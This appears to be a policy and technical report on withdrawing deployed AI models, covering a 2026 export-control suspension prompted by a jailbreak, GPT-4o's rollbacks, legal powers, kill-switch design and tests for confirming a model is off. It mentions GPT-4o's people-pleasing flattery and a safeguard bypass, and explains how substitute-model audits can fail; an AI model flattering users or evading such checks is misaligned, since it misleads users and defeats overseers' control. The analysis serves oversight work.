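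Most of what has been published about customers' losses is anecdote or advocacy. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had offered partial refunds to subscribers who upgraded between 9 and 14 June, which suggests that some people paid for a model they could hardly use. According to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, about 100 security leaders argued that the order disarmed the people who protect computer systems, while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. They wanted the model back, and their letter gave no count of attacks that defenders failed to stop. Anthropic's tests weaken their argument slightly because other models could do the same work, but the tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report.

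### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) attributed the reversal to "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who had asked for more time to move their work, such as developing creative ideas, and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and way of talking.

Researchers found both practical and emotional reasons for the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Other users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building routines around its answers. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and an English-speaking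 one who complained that the new model contradicted itself.

The way OpenAI removed the model also angered people. Of the roughly 57,400 posts that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* sorted by theme, 8,787 were mainly about the company's response and whether users could trust it, slightly more than the 8,548 about experiences with GPT-4o. Other posts were about notice periods and whether the replacement was ready. All these samples come from people who chose to post, so they help explain the protest but don't show what share of users cared.

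OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time did not bring it back. It gave 15 days' notice, and had already made the newer models warmer and easier to customise. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because it appears to count everyone, while OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Some users were attached enough to build their own imitations before the deadline (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

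OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it had little reason to resist users' demands. It would have had a much stronger reason if the model had been dangerous. But users can like a model partly because of its faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, a milder form of the flattery that made OpenAI reverse the April 2025 update. A developer that withdraws a model for encouraging unhealthy attachment should expect the most attached users to protest the most.

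### Does dependence make developers slow to halt?

A developer bears the cost of halting a model, while other people bear most of the harm if it keeps running. Let p be the chance that a suspected fault is real, H the harm it would then cause, s the share of that harm the developer would have to pay for, and C the cost of a halt to the developer. A developer that considers only its own money halts the model when

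p × s × H > C.

Suppose a deployed model has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion in harm, and the developer would pay a tenth of it. The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer's expected share is only $20 million. If halting the model would cost the developer $50 million, it keeps the model running, even though the expected harm is four times that cost.

Halting a model costs the developer more as more customers build on it. The developer loses sales while the model is off, and customers whose own services fail may demand compensation. Some customers will move to a rival that stayed online and never return. Rivals also make a halt less useful, because an attacker can switch to another model as easily as a customer can.

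The cases are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update within days without being ordered to, but it had an earlier version ready and lost no sales by switching back. Anthropic stopped Fable 5 under a legal order, after reportedly resisting a request to do so voluntarily. It may have resisted for financial reasons, or because it believed, as it said, that the fault was minor. In July 2026 Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it separately. After complaints online, it postponed the change until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). That dispute was about price, but it is another example of users delaying a removal.

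The revenue figures count against the argument, at least for a short halt by a company with other models to sell. A longer halt would be harder, because a large customer can need months to move to other models. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War had, by its own account, moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June. If that is right, up to a third of the work still had to be moved three and a half months after the president's order, even though the department strongly wanted to leave.

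Customers may sue a developer for interrupting service, but someone harmed by a model may have a stronger case if the developer knew about the fault and kept the model running.

### Making a halt cheaper

Contracts can reduce C before an emergency. If the terms of sale let the developer suspend a model for safety reasons and set the compensation in advance, perhaps a refund for unused days, the developer doesn't have to weigh an unknown number of lawsuits when deciding whether to suspend it. The clause should require a stated reason, or a developer could use it to drop a product that had merely become unprofitable.

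Critical users, such as hospitals and emergency services, need special treatment, but the developer can't always warn them. OpenAI's business customers knew GPT-4o's retirement date in advance, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that they kept the GPT-5 models for six days longer than other users. On 12 June nobody had notice. The developer therefore needs a list of critical users and a way to reach them at any hour, and those users need a way to work without the model, even if that means going back to staff and paper.

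Customers can rehearse the switch to the substitute model before they need it. A company could run its software on the substitute for an hour every few months, keep separate prompts and tests for each model, and record what fails. Customers who have never tried the substitute are likely to discover its weaknesses only when everyone has to switch. The provider would also learn from these rehearsals how much traffic the substitute will receive, which it needs to know to reserve enough replicas.

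Agreements between providers are the hardest to arrange. Companies could promise each other emergency capacity, or agree to respond to the same fault in the same way so that a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. Competition law may limit such agreements. Anthropic has begun drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately, which may not include a halt.

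On this scale, a jailbreak scores low for added ability if other widely available models can already do the same thing. That is reasonable when stopping one model would protect nobody. But if several companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, each could give a jailbreak of its own model a low score because the other models are available, and all of them would stay online.

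## Who can order a withdrawal and on what grounds

OpenAI chose to reverse its GPT-4o update. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because of a letter signed by the US Secretary of Commerce. A cloud company can also stop hosting a model that its developer still wants to sell.

How much of the fleet a withdrawal covers depends on who orders it. A developer can stop its own service and ask its partners to stop theirs. A partner can normally stop only its own service, within the terms of its contract, and customers can then buy the same model elsewhere. A government can order every company under its jurisdiction to withdraw the model, but it needs a legal basis.

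The June events suggest why a partner might turn to a government. After Amazon's researchers found the way past Fable 5's safeguards, the company's chief executive reportedly took the concern to senior officials. Removing the model from Bedrock alone would have left it available on the Claude website, Google Cloud and Foundry.

### What developers have promised

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. Most of the detail concerns unreleased models. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an exception. Anthropic promised to "de-deploy" a model and substitute a less capable one if the deployed model turned out to have crossed a danger threshold and the company could not quickly protect it well enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions. A rewrite in February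 2026 replaced many of the policy's fixed commitments with published goals and risk reports.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities. It does not cover flattery, the fault that led to OpenAI's best-known rollback.

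Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks comes closer to specifying a trigger. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. That is a very high bar, since the attack is already under way. The company is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, but the proposal doesn't specify who may order a halt.

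### Which laws allow a stop

Four laws come up most often in discussions of withdrawal, and two of them give officials no power to stop a model.

| Law | Can officials stop a deployed model? | Whom it binds | Does it reach a cloud partner directly? | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, on the EU market | Providers of general-purpose models | No, unless the partner is itself the provider | EU courts |
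| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Yes, by requiring a licence, though the authority is disputed | The company that receives the letter | Not through a letter to the developer | Appeal within the Commerce Department; limited court review |
| California's SB 53 | No | Large developers of the most advanced models | No | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | No | Large developers of the most advanced models | No | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |

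#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk. The article doesn't set this condition for a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

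The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the challenge unless a court suspends it.

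The Commission would address its request to Anthropic, which would have to get AWS to act. National authorities have separate powers over companies that supply or use AI systems. An EU order would at least be easier to limit to certain users than the American one was, because it would depend on users' location rather than their nationality.

#### The United States

Congress has not passed a law designed to take an AI model off the market. In June the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

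*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a Cyber Security News article, describes the letter's terms. Anthropic had to apply for a licence through a government website before giving any foreign national access, or face criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. The government had not formally ordered a halt, but Anthropic could hardly apply for licences for millions of foreign users it could not identify.

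The letter bound Anthropic, and AWS acted because Anthropic asked it to. AWS also had a legal reason to agree, since it is illegal under US law to knowingly help another company violate export controls.

A company has few ways to contest such a letter. It can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but the order remains in force during the appeal unless he grants a stay. In this case his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had signed the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

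BIS has since shown it can regulate cloud companies through their hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies to the data centre itself, but it controls who may use the chips and does not stop any particular model.

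#### The states and the voluntary framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no requirement like the "full shutdown" capability in the vetoed SB 1047.

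New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the federal government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the testing framework in August but did not release it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when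 Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The June order explains why a voluntary scheme might rightly be called voluntary. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models from companies that stay outside the scheme, and that the companies now know this (S&P Global, 2026).

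Senators are drafting a bill that would give the government explicit power to block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Senators had published no text by mid-September, and the descriptions concern blocking a release, so the power might not cover a model already in service.

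### Is using a model an export?

U.S. export controls cover goods and technical information sent out of the country. They also cover "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The June letter applied both kinds of control to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Whether the letter is legal depends largely on what Anthropic exports, if anything, when a programmer in Canada sends a prompt and receives an answer.

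In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the law applies most naturally to a model's weights. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses the API, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. It would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

The answers might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something already subject to export controls, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. However, the letter named the two models, not a class of answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary.

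The remaining question is whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict remote access to a model. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

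The government's best reply may be that a foreign company could distill a model by questioning it millions of times and training its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code that people can barely read. A determined engineer can work back from object code to source code, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with a model one.

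The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter itself covered foreign nationals of every country.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The other two analyses, written with the letter's text available, are more doubtful. If their arguments are right, the department had a reasonable case for controlling who handles the weights but a weak case for cutting off ordinary users.

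No court ruled on the question before the department lifted the order. While Anthropic negotiated, its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also intended to seek an injunction. The order was lifted a week later.

### The government's reasons and its conditions

The government has not published its evidence, so its reasons are known only from letters, testimony and officials' remarks. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, gave the fullest account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, which he linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and they imposed the export control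 as a last resort. An unnamed senior official said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company's response had damaged trust.

Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said that "is informed" letters don't require their approval.

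On 26 June Lutnick partly eased the controls. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so the partners did not have to sort their staff by nationality.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments behind the decision to fully lift the controls on 30 June. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

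Anthropic had also fixed the specific bypass with a new classifier. But the commitments go well beyond that fix, and one covers models that did not exist yet. An order issued in response to one fault had become leverage over the company's later releases. That may have been good for safety, but the June letter contained no such request.

### Should the law require a way to halt?

A law could require every large developer to be able to halt a deployed model, or make this a condition of a licence to operate. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

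1. Some dangers appear only after a model's release.
2. Stopping the model reduces them.
3. An order can reach the machines that run it.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the disruption.

The cases support the claim about dangers discovered after launch well. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them, and the US government acted on that finding within three days of the launch. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. But OpenAI fixed its problem with a rollback and Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a filter, so dangers discovered after launch don't always require a full shutdown.

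#### Does stopping one model help?

Anthropic's main objection to the June order was that other models could do the same things. Anthropic later found in tests that its own older models could do them, and so could two rival models that the order did not stop, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

How much this matters depends on what attackers do next. Let H be the harm they would cause with the model, w the share of them who switch to another one after a halt, and q the fraction of the harm they can still do with it. The halt then prevents

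H × (1 − w × q).

Suppose 90% of attackers switch to another model after a halt. If that model is just as useful to them, the halt prevents only 10% of the harm. If they can do only 30% as much harm with it, the halt prevents 73% (1 − 0.9 × 0.3).

Anthropic's tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, and they suggest that q was close to 1 for those tasks. But the order also applied to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so q was presumably well below 1 for that model. The objection is therefore strong for Fable 5 with its safeguards working, but weak for Mythos 5 or for a jailbreak that unlocked most of what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic reported that nobody had found such a jailbreak.

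*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two policies behind this dispute. Under an incremental-risk policy, a government acts only if a model adds something dangerous to what people can already get. Under a capability-based policy, a dangerous ability is enough reason to act, whether or not rival models have it. The capability-based approach is easier to administer because officials do not need to know what every other model can do, and it lets them act before an ability has spread. But it could cover nearly every advanced model. Anthropic similarly warned that applying the June standard across the industry would halt almost all new deployments.

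A capability-based policy would be more persuasive if the government applied it to everyone. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners, at the government's request.

#### Can the order reach the fleet?

The June suspension reached every commercial channel Anthropic had announced, but it is poor evidence of whether an order would reach copies on disconnected government systems. No order can recall weights that anyone can download, so a legal duty would have to apply before a developer hands over its weights. It could require suspension clauses in partner contracts, or encrypted copies that stop working without renewed permission.

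A badly drafted order can also fail to achieve its purpose even if it is carried out on every machine. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the directive did not prevent an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. Anthropic closed that gap only by cutting off Americans too, which the government had not demanded.

#### Is the harm avoided worth the disruption?

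Nobody has published an estimate of the harm that the June order prevented, and the losses of Anthropic's customers are also unmeasured. Still, the formula above gives an idea of what the government would have to show. If a suspension costs everyone together $1 billion and prevents 10% of the expected harm, that harm has to exceed $10 billion for the halt to be worthwhile. If it prevents 73%, about $1.4 billion is enough. (The costs are invented.)

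Outside security specialists mostly thought the order did too much harm. Leaders at Nvidia and Adobe were among those who signed an open letter against it. Industry comments in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* were more mixed. Keven Knight of Talion warned that restrictions would leave Western organisations behind as Chinese models advanced. Andrew Bloster of Black Duck expected security leaders to stay wary of hosted models that could disappear from the market. But Mike Britton of Abnormal AI thought limiting Mythos 5 to vetted organisations was "actually the right model". Some of these people sell or use tools that depend on such models, although they also know the defenders' work at first hand.

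The export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe that a jailbreak gives foreigners a dangerous ability, it is safer to stop access at once and judge the technical merits afterwards, because users can recover from a few days without a model but hospital patients may not recover from an attack. This argument is persuasive for a short halt while experts check the evidence, but it weakens each day as the harm from lost access keeps growing and the experts have had more time to look. The June letter set no deadline for that check.

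The dispute is therefore a stronger argument against how the government used its power than against requiring developers to have a working switch. Having the switch mostly requires rehearsals, contract terms and some engineering, and a developer also needs it for its own emergencies. Deciding when to use it is much harder, and the law could give that decision to different people under different rules.

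### Abuse and attack

A government that can switch off a model can use that power to punish its developer or favour a rival. When the administration issued the June order, it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's restrictions on military use. Rozenshtein quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. This does not show that officials acted in bad faith, but outsiders could not rule it out because the evidence was secret and there was no published standard. European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and cited it when arguing for European alternatives.

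In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed basing such decisions on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

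A narrow law could require each order to identify the weights, the danger and the users it covers, and to expire unless officials renew it. When a US federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar limit would have forced the government to present its evidence or let the model return.

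Court review is a slower safeguard. Legion filed its case 11 days into the suspension, and a full judgment could easily have taken months. For court review to be useful, the law would need to guarantee a hearing within days, before a judge who can see classified evidence and consult independent technical experts.

A criminal or hostile state could also take control of the switch and cut off hundreds of millions of people at once. Requiring several approvers makes this much harder. Suppose five officials hold keys, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing theirs to an attacker. If any one key can halt the model, the attacker's chance of being able to halt it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If the system requires three keys, that chance falls to about 1 in 100,000.

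But the same rule can block a genuine emergency order. If each official has an 80% chance of answering the phone at night, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than three of the five will answer and the model will keep running. If any one of them could give the order alone, the chance that nobody answers would be only 0.03%.

The law could use different rules for starting and continuing a halt. Any one official could stop the model for six hours, but three would have to agree to extend the halt or to let the same official order another. An attacker with one stolen key could then cause a six-hour outage but not a three-week one. The officials would still have to agree in advance on what evidence justifies an extension, the standard that was missing in June.

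## Checking that a model is off

A government that orders a halt, or a developer that writes to its partners requesting one, still has to check whether it happened. "The model is off" can mean four different things, and proof of one may be little evidence for the others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Requests under the model's name fail | Test calls in every channel, from several accounts and regions | The model answers under another name |
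| No other name reaches it | A list of every name and endpoint that leads to the weights, plus tests of which model answers | A loaded replica has no public name |
| No replica is loaded | Inventories of machines, signed reports from the hardware, inspection | Someone can load the stored file again |
| No usable copy remains | Deletion records from every holder, or proof that the only key is gone | Someone has a copy that nobody recorded |

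A model's weights can still be in use when requests for it by name fail. On 30 June, in the last days of the June suspension, requests for Fable 5 still failed everywhere, but approved organisations could already reach the same weights under the name Mythos 5.

Companies also add new names when they build the model into their products. Box, which stores and manages files for businesses, offers Fable 5 to its developers as "aws__claude_fable_5". Because that version runs on AWS, it should stop when AWS refuses requests, but a tester needs the name to confirm this. Greenberg Traurig advised clients in June to check aliases, routing rules and testing environments for anything still pointing to either model.

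An operator doesn't always have to prove all four claims. A suspension succeeds if requests fail under every name the model has. Only a recall or deletion requires evidence that no usable copy remains.

### Calling the model from outside

The simplest test is to send the model a short request and see whether it answers. A single failure doesn't prove the model is off, because the account may be out of credit or the service may be down. For example, IsDown lists errors across several Claude models on 11 June, the day before the order. A tester can rule out most such causes by calling another model from the same account at the same time.

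That second model can also have problems. IsDown lists errors on Opus 4.8 from 02:03 UTC on 13 June, four minutes after Willison's first refusal from Fable 5. Former Fable users may have overloaded it, but Opus 4.8 also had trouble on 15 and 16 June. The wording of the error is another clue, since an ordinary outage would be unlikely to produce the message Willison received, which recommended a replacement.

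More calls are needed to find a partial failure. Suppose one router missed the update, so that 1% of requests still reach a working replica. The chance that n test calls all miss it is

0.99^n.

With 100 calls that chance is 37%, and about 300 calls reduce it to 5%. This assumes every call is equally likely to reach the faulty router. Calls from one account in one city may all take the same path, so 300 of them could miss a fault that users elsewhere encounter constantly. It is better to spread the calls across accounts, regions, endpoints and forms of the model's name.

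An answer doesn't prove that the model is running. It may come from a customer's cache, or a reseller may be selling a different model under its name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that the models one unofficial reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers in mathematics and science from those of the official services. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because it may give the wrong one. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

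### Identifying the model that answers

Researchers have developed tests that identify a model from patterns in its answers. Most are meant for customers who suspect a reseller of substituting a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early approach, which statistically compares answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. With about ten answers per prompt, the paper's best test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024.

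A newer test needs much shorter answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose a letter, number or colour from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, and these options differ from one model to the next. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the genuine model.

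Take an invented question on which the genuine model chose 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the service under test chose it in 20 of 50. Together that is 620 sevens in 1,050 answers, or 59%, so a service running the same model should have produced about 29.5 sevens rather than 20. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures the gap by adding up

(observed − expected)² / expected

for sevens and for other answers, in both sets. Here it comes to 7.9. Two samples from the same model would differ this much only about 0.5% of the time, so the question's p-value is 0.005.

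The test then combines the five p-values by averaging tan[π(0.5 − p)] over the questions. If the other four have p-values of 0.5, each contributes zero, and the average is 63.7/5 = 12.7. That converts back into a combined p-value of

0.5 − arctan(12.7)/π ≈ 0.025.

The p-value is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the service fails the test. A clear difference on one question is enough, even when the other four show none.

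Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models they studied at different budgets, an audit of 250 requests was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

#### Using the tests after a halt

A customer checking a reseller hopes that the answers match, but an inspector after a halt is looking for the withdrawn model under another name, so a match is a bad sign. Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its settings in up to 26 ways, for instance by adding instructions or a long neutral text. Under every large change they tried, GPT-6 Sol failed to match its own stored answers in all audits. This weakness is more serious for the inspector, who would wrongly conclude that the model is off, than for the customer, who would get a false alarm.

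Inspectors could instead check which of several known models best fits the answers. In simulations with 15 candidates, Miao and colleagues identified the right model 98% of the time with five answers per question and 99.9% with ten. But the simulations left the settings unchanged, so they don't show whether this approach solves the problem.

Either way, the inspector needs stored answers from the withdrawn model (5,000 in this design), and outsiders can't collect them once it is off. Fable 5 was on sale for three days, which was long enough to collect the answers, but only for someone who had thought to do so in advance.

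Searching many services for a withdrawn model can produce more false matches than true ones. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested 165 models with about 326,000 requests for single-token answers, at a total cost of under $35. Its equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that when the test was set to make both error rates equal, it missed 7.3% of true matches and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. If an inspector used it at that setting on 500 services, five of which were secretly running the withdrawn model, it would probably catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about 36 others, so each match would need a second check.

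#### When only some answers come from the withdrawn model

After a rollback, a few forgotten replicas might keep running the newer version. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for such mixtures. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, corrects for shifts that affect all the answers (such as a different temperature setting), and counts those that remain very surprising.

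When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. Adapted versions of two older tests, including one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing at this level in the short-answer comparisons.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) offers a test called IRIS that estimates the share of requests going to another model and names that model. It needs only answers from the service being tested, but whoever runs it must have the advertised model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer or someone it trusts can use it. In tests with ordinary user settings, some answers came from the previous version of the same model, a case that matters for rollbacks. IRIS caught this 69% of the time when one company served the older version, but never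 when the model's developer did, even with 400 requests.

Old conversations can also make these tests less reliable, because a model that continues another model's conversation picks up its style. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing. It distinguished Claude Haiku 5.5 from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87% of Haiku's own conversations, but in only 54% of those that Sonnet had started and Haiku continued. If a substitute takes over a Fable 5 conversation, an inspector reading the later part might mistake the substitute for Fable.

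Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the model that is supposed to be answering and comparing its replies with those of the model under test. On two closed models, this caught 81% of substitutions after four replies, with 5.6% false alarms. The comparison would still be possible after a halt because the announced substitute would still be available to buy.

An inspector can also look for a change in an endpoint without identifying the model behind it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Its method needs the probability of each word, which many services don't report. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without these probabilities. It uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that even a tiny change in the model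 shifts its answers, and was tried on 131 endpoints. Hourly tracking could show roughly when each channel switched during a rollback, if it began before the switch.

### Evidence from inside the fleet

Outside tests can't find a replica that has no public name. For that, an inspector needs the operator's own records.

Router logs show when each channel last passed a request to the model and how many it passed after the order. They cover only requests that went through the router, so an inspector should compare them with records from other systems, such as customers' bills and chip activity. If the router recorded no requests after noon but the billing system charged for requests made at three, one of the records is wrong or a route bypasses the router.

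An inventory of replicas and weight files should identify each file by its name and its digest, a short number computed from the contents. Two files with the same digest are almost certainly identical, even if their names differ. A partner's confirmation is more useful if it gives the time of the last answer on each endpoint, the number of replicas unloaded and the location of every remaining file, because "We have disabled the model" could mean only that the partner removed a menu entry.

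Hardware attestation can make some of these statements harder to fake, but the weights often arrive separately, after the machine has measured its software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) therefore puts the expected digests in the measured software, which checks the downloaded weights against them before loading the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes the digest once at startup and ties it to each answer in a signed statement.

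These designs are good at proving which model a machine runs. To prove that no machine runs the withdrawn model, the inspector needs a complete list of the machines that could run it and a report from each one. Each report should include the digest of a permitted model. Searching for the withdrawn model's digest isn't enough, because changing one number in the file changes the digest.

Hardware-based checks also have limits. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a fast way to check weights on the GPU, but the method's hardware-signed proof depends on newer Intel technology. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia did not claim at the time to protect against sophisticated physical tampering. For training runs, the same paper suggests that operators give auditors logs of the work their machines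 did. Operators could do the same for a halted model.

Inspectors can visit data centres and examine machines chosen at random, but a small sample can easily miss a few replicas. If 20 of 2,000 machines still hold the model, inspecting 100 at random misses all 20 about 36% of the time.

An inspector who finds no loaded replicas still has to account for the model's stored files. If every copy is encrypted and one broker controls the only key, the inspector can concentrate on the key. Otherwise, the inspector has to rely mainly on deletion certificates from the holders of the copies.

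### The signals of June 2026

Willison's log covers only one account and places the end of its access within a 61-second window. The published log stops at the first refusal, so it doesn't show whether a later call would also have failed.

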